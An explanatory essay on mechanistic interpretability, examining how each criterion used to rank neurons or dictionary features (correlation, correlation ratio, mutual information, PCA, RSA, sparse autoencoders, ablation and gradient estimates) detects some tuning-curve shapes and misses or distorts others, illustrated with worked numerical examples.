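# How the criterion used to search for features decides which mechanisms interpretability finds

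## Features, tuning curves and the scores used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. When a language model reads a sentence, each internal component produces a number, called its activation, for every word or word fragment. Researchers look for a relation between these activations and something they can name, such as the language of the text or the length of the current line. In the mid-2010s they could still do this by eye. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early studies in which people inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

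Nobody can examine every component of a current model by hand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. One layer of it has 10,240 neurons, and the learned dictionaries that researchers often study in place of neurons are much larger. One dictionary for Gemma has about 262,000 entries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built one with 34 million, according to *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. At a minute per entry, reading all 34 million would take one person nearly three centuries of full-time work. Researchers therefore score every component by some selection criterion and study the ones that rank highest. Low-ranking components mostly go unexamined, so the mechanism that researchers describe is made of components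 that scored well on the criterion.

### Units, directions and superposition

A unit is any single component whose activity researchers can measure. It may be a neuron, an entry in a learned dictionary, or an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text.

A direction is a weighted mixture of a network's units, or neurons. Similarly, "uptown" in Manhattan mixes north with some east, so a person walking uptown in a straight line changes both latitude and longitude. Networks can store a property along a direction that mixes several neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two properties lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties without losing any information. Researchers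 call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

A feature is provisionally any internal pattern, in one unit or across many, that goes with an identifiable property such as "this text is in Hebrew". A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, the independent numbers available to store them. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features that are each either 0 or 1 share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. If *h* is 1, only the first feature is active; if it is −1, only the second is. If *h* is 0, either both are active or neither is. When both features are rare, they are even more rarely active together, so *h* nearly always determines the values of both.

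### Tuning curves and their shapes

Neuroscientists have long described single units by their tuning curves, which plot a unit's average activity against the value of some variable. An experimenter presents each value many times and averages the responses. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station. Their classic example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found neurons in the visual cortex whose firing depended on the edge's orientation. The same procedure works on a language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activity of Gemma's neurons and dictionary entries against a count of characters in the line.

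Three shapes of tuning curve matter here. A tuning curve plots average activity against the value of a variable. In a monotonic code, the curve only rises or only falls, though it may flatten into a plateau. Many touch neurons, for example, respond more strongly the harder the skin is pressed.

A bump-tuned code stays low over most of the range, peaks at one value, such as 40, and falls on both sides of it. *For Some Sensory Neurons, Motor Response Shapes Their Output* (Robinson, 2006) describes neurons that fire most when a bar in the visual field is at a particular angle and less as it tilts away from that angle in either direction. Head direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal's head points, are also bump-tuned. Their firing returns to its resting level once the head has turned about 45 degrees from the preferred direction.

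A multi-peaked code has a tuning curve with several peaks, which may be evenly spaced (at 10, 20, 30 and so on) or scattered. For example, road traffic plotted against the hour of the day has two peaks, one for each rush hour.

Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, notes that tuning curves shaped like ramps and single bumps are both common among sensory neurons, and that some populations mix them, with a few cells showing a bump on top of a ramp. Salinas proposes that the shape depends on what the animal does with the signal. A loud sound or a high-contrast image calls for action more often than a faint one, whereas no tilt of a bar is more urgent than another. In computer experiments, the best tuning curves were ramps when the responses they had to drive were ramps, and peaked when those responses went up and down.

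The shape also determines how much one unit's activity reveals about the variable. On the slope of a ramp, each level of activity corresponds to one value. But *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* shows that on the plateau, a wide range of values produces the same strong response. With a bump, a strong response narrows the value down well, but a moderate one leaves two candidates, one on each side of the peak. A unit with five similar peaks would leave about ten. In these ambiguous cases, other units are needed to determine the value.

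Place cells are the best-known example of units that together represent a variable. They are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and each becomes active when the animal enters one particular place, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different place fields, so the set of active cells indicates where the animal is. Interpretability researchers have compared place cells with features in language models that each respond to one range of a variable's values.

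Tuning curves can also be described geometrically. If each unit has its own axis, the activity of the whole population is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the point moves along a curve as the variable changes. Researchers call this curve, or the surface that results when two variables change, a manifold. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that two units with sine-wave tuning curves a quarter of a cycle apart trace a circle, while a population with narrow, bump-shaped tuning curves traces a strongly bent curve that spans many dimensions. Tiling means covering a manifold with features that each respond to one stretch of it.

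Tuning curves determine the geometry of a population's responses, but different tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei rotate the whole set of responses of a population of bump-tuned units, which preserves every distance between responses but makes the individual tuning curves look quite different. A score that depends only on the geometry is therefore the same for both populations.

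### Four families of selection criterion

The scores in use fall into four families, and each puts a different question to a unit.

A correlation score measures how strongly a unit's activity is associated with a variable the researcher chose beforehand. The simplest versions are an ordinary correlation coefficient and the difference in average activity between texts that contain a concept and texts that do not. A linear probe applies the idea to many units together. It is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict the variable from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Researchers can then rank the units by their weights, which is how a 2019 method in the survey by Barez and colleagues picked out neurons for a concept.

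Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also belongs in this family, because it compares activity with something the researcher supplies. It measures how different the network's responses are for every pair of inputs, puts the results in a table, and compares that table with a reference. The table is like the mileage chart in a road atlas, which lists the distance between every two towns and stays the same if you rotate the map.

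A variance score measures how much of the total variation in the activations lies along a given direction, so the researcher doesn't have to name a variable first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*). If PCA were run on people's height, arm length and shoe size, the first direction would probably represent something like "overall size". In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a small recurrent network to follow its internal state word by word through a sentence.

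A sparsity score measures whether a unit belongs to a set of parts from which any activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many entries active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists entries that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, to sycophantic phrases and to Hebrew script. A transcoder, the kind of dictionary in the Gemma study, applies the same method to a layer's computation, predicting the layer's output from its input.

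The last family measures causal effect, meaning how the output changes when a component is changed. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or neutralises the component and observes the result. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activity with its activity on a different input. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated the contributions of a group of dictionary entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

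Studies often use one of these scores to draw up a shortlist and another to test it. In the addition experiment, earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for dictionary entries that fed into the same small part of that layer's output before they ablated anything. The order matters because an intervention can confirm or reject candidates on the shortlist but gives no information about units left off it.

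### What counts as a feature

There are several families partly because researchers disagree about what they are looking for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that "feature" can mean either a piece of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a positive tone in a review. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word used for neurons, linear directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

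How researchers define a feature influences which score they use to find it. Someone who defines features as properties of the input will tend to correlate units with those properties. Someone who defines them as directions will tend to look for the directions that carry the most variance or reconstruct the activations most efficiently. If a feature is a step in a computation, only an intervention can show that the step has any effect. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives an example that fits this last definition but is awkward for the others. A program may keep a counter of how many times it has gone round a loop. The counter has a definite function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who correlates units with input properties would probably miss it.

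Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally influence it. Shi and colleagues instead grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. A successful linear probe ranks near the bottom of this scale.

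### Missing a code and imposing a shape

A criterion can mislead by missing a code that is there or by imposing its own shape on the results.

The bank-balance example shows how a linear probe can miss features. Suppose each of the two features is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe of the shared number recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers a share of 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 99% when *p* is 1%. A researcher who had only the linear probe might well conclude that the network represents both features poorly.

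PCA can impose a shape that isn't in the data. Dyer and Kording discuss work by Maxwell Shinn, who applied PCA to smooth, short-lived signals that differed mainly in when they occurred. The components were waves, although nothing in the data oscillated. A row of bump-tuned units with different preferred values is much the same kind of data. Dyer and Kording also show that datasets with very different shapes can have the same components, using a plain oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

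Sparse dictionaries can do something similar. The DeepMind essay describes a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough dictionary could learn nine entries instead, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Each entry would look clear, but together they would hide the fact that the model treats colour and shape separately. Hindupur and colleagues argue that every sparse autoencoder design has this problem, because each assumes that concepts are arranged in a certain way and is best at finding concepts that fit.

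A low score is a reason to try another decoder or criterion before concluding that a code is absent. A high score needs a control, which means running the same procedure where the structure cannot be present or where the method has had little chance to learn it. Shi and colleagues cite one such control, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

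## What each score can and cannot detect

Four imaginary units show how the scores disagree. Suppose a variable *x*, such as the number of items in a list that a language model is reading, takes each whole number from 1 to 9 equally often. Unit R is a ramp, with activity that rises in equal steps from 0 at *x* = 1 to 1 at *x* = 9. Unit B has a single bump, with activity 1 when *x* is 5 and 0 otherwise. Unit D is the same except that its bump is at 8, and unit M has two peaks, at 2 and 8. The units have no noise, so *x* completely determines the activity of all four.

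| Unit | Active at | Correlation with *x* | Correlation ratio | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | rising from 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 0.104 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.099 |
| D | 8 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.099 |
| M | 2 and 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 bits | 0.173 |

A researcher who ranked these units by correlation would study R, might look at D, and would never get to B or M. Ranking by variance puts M first. The correlation ratio cannot distinguish the four units.

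### Pearson correlation

The ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's, starts from the covariance, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Dividing by the two standard deviations puts the result between −1 and 1. With *y* for the unit's activity:

*r* = Cov(*x*, *y*) / (sd(*x*) · sd(*y*))

If a unit is 1 at a single value *c* and 0 elsewhere, its covariance with *x* is *p*(*c*) · (*c* − mean of *x*), where *p*(*c*) is the share of inputs with the value *c*. The mean of *x* is 5. D's value is 3 above the mean, so its covariance is 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 and its correlation is 0.41. B's covariance is zero because its value equals the mean. M's covariance is also zero, because its peaks are 3 below and 3 above the mean and their contributions cancel.

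The same thing happens with smooth tuning curves. Suppose *x* follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit's activity is *f*(*x*). Write φ for the height of the bell curve. Its slope is φ′(*x*) = −*x*φ(*x*), so

Cov(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = ∫ *x* *f*(*x*) φ(*x*) d*x* = −∫ *f*(*x*) φ′(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *f*′(*x*) φ(*x*) d*x* = E[*f*′(*x*)],

where E means the average over inputs. The third step is integration by parts, and the boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls to zero so quickly. The covariance is thus the average slope of the tuning curve, with common values counting for more than rare ones. If the curve is symmetric about the mean, every upward slope on one side has an equal downward slope on the other, and the average is zero. A bump centred on the mean has no correlation with its own variable, however tall or narrow it is.

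A unit in a network usually responds to a weighted sum of many inputs, *w*·*x*. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the same calculation for each one in turn gives

Cov(*x*, *f*(*w*·*x*)) = E[*f*′(*w*·*x*)] · *w*.

The covariance points along *w*, so linear regression finds the direction the unit responds to even when *f* is far from linear. Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu (2017), in *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models*, use this identity to explain why linear methods work well on non-linear data. They also point out that the method finds no direction when the average slope of *f* is zero, as it is for *f*(*u*) = *u*².

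A monotonic code cannot disappear in this way. If the tuning curve never falls, the larger of two independently drawn inputs never has the lower activity, so the difference in input times the difference in activity is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance, which must therefore be positive unless the curve is flat. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give this argument and also simulate curves between monotonic and symmetric. Their curves had the form *kz*⁴ + *z*³/*k*, with ten Gaussian inputs. When *k* was small, the cubic term dominated, the curve was almost monotonic, and regression recovered the direction well. As *k* grew, the symmetric term dominated and the estimates got worse.

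Which units a correlation score misses depends on the inputs the researcher chooses. In a network with nine units like B and D, one for each value of *x*, the correlations run from −0.55 for the unit at 1, through 0 for B, to 0.55 for the unit at 9. A researcher who kept every unit with a correlation above 0.4 in size would keep those at 1, 2, 8 and 9. The network would then seem to have detectors only for very small and very large numbers. But if the researcher had tested only the values 1 to 5, B's correlation would have been 0.71. Repeating the analysis on each half of the range is therefore an easy way to check for units whose response peaks in the middle.

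Linear probes have a related problem. A probe trained on all nine units can predict *x* perfectly by giving each unit a weight equal to its preferred value, *c*. But probes usually include a constant term and penalise large weights, which makes the best weights proportional to *c* − 5, so B gets a weight of zero. The probe correctly shows that the population represents *x*, but ranking the units by probe weight still puts B last.

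Rank correlations don't help. According to *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026), Pearson's coefficient measures linear dependence, while the standard rank coefficients, Spearman's and Kendall's, capture monotone dependence. Spearman's coefficient replaces each number with its position in the sorted list. This turns a curve that only rises into a straight line, but a curve that rises and then falls still does so after ranking. In the example, Spearman's coefficient equals Pearson's for all four units.

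Pearson's coefficient also depends on the order of a unit's activity levels. If R's nine levels were assigned to the values of *x* in any other order, the unit would still identify *x* exactly, but its correlation with *x* would be lower. *A geometric view on Pearson's correlation coefficient* (2018) shows that, among all such one-to-one arrangements, the covariance is largest when the levels rise with *x*. For periodic codes, the correlation can be zero. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) recounts an early demonstration with a cosine wave that had zero overall correlation with *x* even though *x* determined it completely.

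### Adding a squared term

An obvious repair is to add a curved predictor to the regression. B is active where (*x* − 5)² is smallest, and its correlation with that square is −0.40. This improves on zero but accounts for only 16% of B's variance, because a parabola fits a narrow bump poorly. For M the figure is about 5%. Higher powers help, but fitting B exactly takes a polynomial of degree eight, which can fit any unit when there are only nine values.

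For Gaussian inputs the squared term has an identity of its own, which follows from applying the first one twice:

E[*f*(*x*) · (*x*² − 1)] = E[*f*″(*x*)]

The right-hand side is the average curvature of the tuning curve, which is not zero for a central bump. With many inputs, the corresponding average is a matrix proportional to *w* *w*ᵀ, so it reveals the unit's direction but not its sign. Yang and colleagues recover *w* this way for *f*(*u*) = *u*², where the first identity fails. Neuroscientists compute much the same two averages in spike-triggered analysis, the study of the stimuli that came just before a neuron fired.

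Both averages miss some codes. Suppose a code has two narrow bumps of equal height, one about a standard deviation above the mean and the other the same distance below it. The bumps contribute almost nothing to the second average, because *x*² − 1 is zero at one standard deviation from the mean. They contribute nothing to the first because they are symmetric. A researcher could add third and fourth powers, but each new term is another guess about the shape of the code.

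### The correlation ratio

The correlation ratio avoids guessing by using the tuning curve itself. If *m*(*x*) is the unit's average activity at each value of *x*, the ratio is

η² = Var(*m*(*x*)) / Var(*y*),

the share of the unit's variance that remains after averaging over all inputs with the same *x*. (Some writers use the name for its square root, η.) Bickel (2022), in *Measures of independence and functional dependence*, shows that it is also the largest squared correlation that the unit can have with any function of *x*. The reason is short. For any function *g*, the covariance of *y* with *g*(*x*) equals the covariance of *m*(*x*) with *g*(*x*), which cannot exceed sd(*m*) · sd(*g*). The maximum occurs when *g* is the tuning curve. Pearson's coefficient allows only straight lines for *g*, so its size can never exceed η, as *When is Menzerath-Altmann law mathematically trivial?* (2012),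 a paper on a statistical law of language, also notes.

The correlation ratio is 1 for all four example units because they have no noise. With noise, the ratio depends on how much the tuning curve varies, and narrow bumps vary little because they are nearly always off. When each unit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, R scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52. If *x* then runs from 1 to 100 and B is still active at only one value, R drops slightly to 0.49, but B falls to 0.10. The correlation ratio can detect any shape of tuning curve, but it still tends to rank broad curves above narrow ones.

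Small samples inflate the ratio. If the variable has *k* values and the researcher takes *n* readings in total, a unit with no relation to the variable scores (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) on average. With nine values, that average is 0.09 for ten readings of each value and 0.31 for three. With one reading of each, every unit scores exactly 1. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher called the measure's usefulness "extremely limited", noting that it depends on the number of groups. To see how high a unit can score by chance, the researcher can shuffle the values of *x* among the readings and recompute the score many times.

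The ratio depends on how the researcher groups the inputs, even with plenty of data. If the only label is whether *x* is above 5, R keeps a ratio of 0.75 while B drops from 1 to 0.10. With just two groups, the ratio equals Pearson's coefficient squared, so it no longer has an advantage over that coefficient. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) used the ratio with two-group labels to score neurons in Llama 3 8B, marking sentences in one language as 1 and all others as 0. A neuron that fired for both Japanese and Korean would score lower on each language's test, because its activity for the other language would count as unexplained variation.

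The correlation ratio also misses units whose average activity is the same at every value of *x* but whose distribution of activity changes. For example, a unit might have activity 0.5 at every value except 5, where it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Its tuning curve is flat, so its correlation ratio is 0. But its activity differs from 0.5 whenever *x* is 5 and only then, so the unit is exactly as informative as B.

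Chatterjee's coefficient closes this gap. To compute it, sort the *n* readings by *x*, replace each activity with its rank *r*ᵢ, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *r*ᵢ| / (*n*² − 1)

If *x* determines the activity, neighbouring readings have similar ranks and the jumps are small. *A new coefficient of correlation* (2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the coefficient is 0 only when the two quantities are independent and 1 only when the activity is a function of *x*. It needs a fair amount of data to approach 1, since R scores 0.7 on nine readings and 0.97 on 99. It is also poor at detecting faint relations, which is a real drawback when screening thousands of noisy units. Bickel shows that when the dependence is weak relative to the number of readings, a test based on the coefficient generally does no better than chance, while some older tests of independence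 keep some power.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a reading of the unit reduces uncertainty about the variable. In bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, it is

I(*x*; *y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero only if *x* and *y* are independent, so no form of dependence escapes it in principle. For units without noise it equals the entropy of the unit's own activity. R has nine equally likely levels, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. B is on for one input in nine, which gives 1/9 × log₂ 9 + 8/9 × log₂ (9/8) = 0.50 bits.

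Ranking by mutual information therefore favours units with many levels. B scores less than a sixth as much as R, although its activation shows with certainty whether *x* is 5. M scores higher than B because it is active more often, even though it only narrows *x* to two values when active, while B narrows it to one. The nine single-value units together carry the full 3.17 bits, but each one alone would rank below R and M.

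Mutual information ignores the size of a difference in activity, which causes trouble in networks that compute without noise. Adding a ramp a thousandth as tall as R to unit B gives B a slightly different activity at every value of *x*. This raises its mutual information from 0.50 to 3.17 bits, even if nothing later in the network responds to such small differences. In practice, researchers sort activity into bins or use an estimator that smooths it, so the bin width or the amount of smoothing affects the ranking. With limited data, a direct estimate from counts also gives units unrelated to the variable a score above zero on average, because the estimate is never negative.

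Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, shuffle the labels to test whether a score could have arisen by chance. They studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, on records from a hospital emergency department. For each neuron and each diagnosis, they calculated a version of mutual information scaled from 0 to 1, which they call saliency. A second score, selectivity, is the share of a neuron's total saliency for one diagnosis. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed the shuffling test on both scores.

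Knauer and colleagues then compared the neurons that scored highest on saliency and selectivity with those chosen by sparse probes, which predict a diagnosis from a few neurons. The probes found only some of the top-scoring neurons and missed the most selective. This shows that two reasonable criteria pick different neurons from the same network, but it doesn't establish that the probes chose badly, because the comparison used the saliency and selectivity scores as its standard. Selectivity also depends on the list of diagnoses, as they point out, because a shorter list tends to give every neuron a higher share.

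### Variance and similarity

For a direction *u* of length 1 and a table Σ of the covariances between units, the variance by which PCA ranks directions is

Var(*u*·*a*) = *u*ᵀ Σ *u*,

where *a* is the list of activations. It is largest for the first principal component. The variable *x* appears nowhere in the formula, so a high score says nothing about what a direction represents.

The score also depends on the scale of each unit's activity. Doubling R's activity and halving the weights with which later layers read it does not change what the network computes, but it quadruples R's variance, from 0.104 to 0.417. R's share of the squared weights in the first principal component of the four example units then rises from about 3% to about 93%. Researchers can rescale every unit to the same variance before running PCA, but this magnifies units that contain little except noise.

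Such differences in scale arise in trained networks without being deliberately built in. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly non-linear. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, where each property needed only a final yes-or-no decision, the linear property accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the non-linear one for about 5%. A plot of the first few principal components showed clear clusters for the linear property and little sign of the non-linear one.

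Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Another part arose because a network can compute a non-linear property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more directions. Neither cause is related to how much the output depends on the property.

PCA also imposes waves on bump-tuned units, as Dyer and Kording's discussion of Shinn's work suggested. The clearest case is a ring of units with evenly spaced preferred values and equal, overlapping bumps, such as an idealised set of head direction cells. If an animal faces every direction equally often, the covariance of two units depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. Multiplying a pattern of weights by the covariance table therefore adds up scaled copies of the pattern, shifted left and right by equal amounts. If the pattern is a cosine wave, the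 copies add up to the same wave, rescaled. A principal component is a pattern that this multiplication only rescales, so the components of this ring are waves.

For RSA, the squared distance between the responses to two values *x* and *x*′ adds up the squared differences across all units:

*d*²(*x*, *x*′) = Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ(*x*) − *y*ᵢ(*x*′))²

Each unit contributes, on average, twice its variance to the squared distance between the representations of two randomly drawn inputs, so high-variance signals dominate RSA as they do PCA. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network computing both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard properties looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy properties.

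The result of RSA also depends on the reference. Suppose the reference is the ordinary number line, on which 2 is closer to 3 than to 9. R matches it perfectly. A population of nine single-value units puts every two numbers √2 apart, so the distances in its table don't vary and can't correlate with the reference. RSA would therefore not detect a number line in this population, even though a linear probe can read the number from it exactly.

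### Sparse reconstruction

Write a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a matrix *W* with one column per entry, and let *z* list how strongly each entry is active for an activation *a*. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the basic version, which minimises the average of

‖*Wz* + *b* − *a*‖² + 2λ Σ *z*ᵢ, with every *z*ᵢ ≥ 0 and every column of *W* of length 1.

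The first term is the rebuilding error, with *b* a constant offset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity.

For an isolated feature that has strength *h* when present, the best activity *z* for its dictionary entry minimises (*z* − *h*)² + 2λ*z*. The solution is *z* = *h* − λ if *h* is larger than λ, and zero otherwise. The dictionary therefore misses features weaker than λ and underestimates the strength of the rest by λ. If a feature stronger than λ is present on a fraction *p* of inputs, having an entry for it lowers the total loss by *p*(*h* − λ)². When the dictionary has fewer entries than the network has features, rare and weak features are the first to be left out.

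The penalty also favours B over R. The two have almost the same variance, but B's average activity is 1/9 and R's is 1/2, so an entry that copied R would incur four and a half times the penalty. Splitting R between two entries reduces the penalty. Dorrell gives an exact solution for a single variable when the penalty is small. If the variable is at its minimum at least half the time, the best dictionary uses one entry. Otherwise it uses two, pointing in opposite directions from the median. R would therefore become one feature that grows as *x* rises above 5 and another that grows as *x* falls below 5. Earlier researchers had found such opposite pairs in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the entries could take negative values, which suggests that the method had produced them.

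Nested categories cause a different error. Suppose a network has one feature for dogs and another for labradors. The labrador feature is never active without the dog feature, and Dorrell proves that no optimal dictionary can contain such a pair. An optimal dictionary will instead contain "labrador" and something like "dog, but not a labrador". In the numerical example, features for "above 5" and "exactly 8" would become "exactly 8" and "6, 7 or 9".

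A larger dictionary splits the data into finer features. When two entries combine to rebuild one activation, their total activity is at least the distance from the offset to that activation, just as two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A new entry pointing straight from the offset to the activation would rebuild it with a smaller penalty. With enough entries, the best dictionary therefore has one for every separate direction in which the data lie. If a network stores a number as a position on a smooth curve, a large dictionary will tend to tile the curve with features, each responding most strongly near one position and more weakly on either side.

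Dorrell's proofs concern ideal dictionaries, which actual training may not produce. He therefore tested a dictionary trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its 3,700 active features form about 14 million ordered pairs, and he found none that broke the rule he had derived for how features may overlap. When he applied the same dictionary to other layers, or to computer code and French or German text, he found violations, many of them nested pairs. Finding no nested features when a dictionary is applied to its own training data is therefore poor evidence that the network has none.

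### Causal effect

The causal scores don't use the tuning curve. If *L*(*a*) is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of ablating unit *i* is

*L*(*a* with *a*ᵢ set to a fixed value) − *L*(*a*),

averaged over inputs. The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's mean. For activation patching it becomes *a*ᵢ′, the unit's activity on a second input.

These scores depend on the task, so a unit with no effect on one task may be essential to another. Suppose the network has to determine whether *x* is 5 and uses B to do so. Setting B to zero makes it miss every 5, while setting R to zero changes nothing. If the task is instead to determine whether *x* is above 5, and the network outputs yes when R is above 0.5, then only R matters. Setting it to zero makes the network wrong on four of the nine values.

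Ablation does not always remove information. R's activity is 0 when *x* is 1, so zeroing R gives the network the signal for a very small number. If the task were to say whether *x* is below 5, zeroing R would make the network answer yes every time and get five of the nine values wrong. Setting R to its mean of 0.5 would make it answer no every time and get four wrong. The score therefore depends on the replacement value, even though the unit and its role are the same.

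Patching scores depend on which input pairs are used. Patching B changes the answer to "is it 5?" only when exactly one of the two inputs is a 5, which is true of about 20% of random pairs. Patching R changes the answer to "is it above 5?" in 49% of random pairs. Rarely active units therefore get low average scores even when the output depends on them entirely, unless the experimenter picks pairs in which the unit's activation differs.

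Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose the network has two copies of B and outputs yes if either is active. Removing either copy alone changes no answers, so both score exactly zero, although removing the two together destroys the ability. A researcher could test pairs of units, but a layer of 10,240 neurons, like those in Gemma 3 4B, has about 52 million pairs, and testing pairs would still miss B if the network had three copies. If the network instead outputs yes only when both copies are active, the score exaggerates each copy's effect. Removing either one ruins the performance, so each seems to be responsible for all of it.

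Ablating a whole group of neurons avoids some of these problems. Tezuka and Inoue looked in the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B for neurons that move the representation of a foreign-language sentence towards a region centred on English, which all the languages seem to share. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each language to zero, about 0.2% of the total, and tested the model on questions it had answered reasonably well. Its word-overlap score against the correct answers, which had been about 0.65, fell by 0.49 for Italian, 0.41 for Dutch, 0.15 for Japanese and 0.06 for Korean. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers never lowered the score by more than 0.04. Randomly chosen neurons may contribute little to anything, however, so a control group with similar levels of activity would have been a stricter test.

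The same neurons had low correlation ratios with the language of the sentence: 0.16 for Japanese, 0.05 for Korean, and 0.03 for Italian and Dutch, where the ablation did the most damage. A search for neurons that respond to Italian would probably have missed most of this group. But ablating the neurons as a group cannot show which of the 1,000 caused the damage.

Running the model once for every unit is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activity changes slightly:

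estimated effect = (*a*ᵢ′ − *a*ᵢ) · ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every unit. The gradient-based estimate of a unit's effect on the output is exact if the output is a linear function of the unit's activity, but it can fail badly where the output has levelled off.

Suppose the probability of answering "yes, it is 5" is 1/(1 + e^−*s*), with *s* = 20B − 10. This S-shaped curve is close to 0 when B is 0 and close to 1 when B is 1. Turning B off on an input of 5 lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.00005. But the curve is almost flat at both ends, so the gradient estimate of the change is only 0.0009 in size, about 1,100 times too small, and B would drop out of most shortlists. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between B = 0 and B = 1 gives 0.998, close to the true change, but takes ten times as much computation. Averaging would not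 help with redundant copies, because the true effect of removing one of them is zero.

The table below compares the scores by the codes they find, the codes they miss and the shape they tend to give the results.

| Criterion | Codes it detects | Codes it misses or ranks low | Shape it imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, weights of a linear probe | Monotonic codes; bumps far from the mean | Bumps at the mean; peaks or waves symmetric about it | A straight line; a tiled range looks like detectors for extremes |
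| Correlation with a squared term added | Central bumps, in part | Narrow bumps; paired peaks about one standard deviation from the mean | A parabola |
| Correlation ratio | Any tuning curve that isn't flat | Narrow bumps in noise; units whose average stays constant | The researcher's grouping of the values |
| Mutual information | Any dependence, given enough data | Units with few levels, including single bumps | The researcher's bins or smoothing |
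| Variance (PCA) | Signals with a large scale | Small signals, however important | Waves, when the units are evenly spaced bumps |
| RSA | Codes whose distances match the reference | Small signals; separate bumps, when the reference is a line | The geometry of the reference |
| Sparse reconstruction | Strong features that are usually off | Features weaker than the penalty; ramps and nested categories as wholes | Half-ramps, subcategories and tiles |
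| Ablation and patching | Units that the chosen output depends on | Redundant units; units that rarely differ between the chosen inputs | A mechanism made of parts that matter singly |
| Gradient approximation | Units with a roughly proportional effect | Redundant units; units whose effect has saturated | A straight-line effect on the output |

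## Experiments where the right answer is known

When researchers train a small network on an artificial task, they decide beforehand what it has to compute. They can also skip the network and build artificial activations out of shapes they have chosen. In both cases they can compare what a selection criterion finds with what is really there.

### Two properties learned equally well

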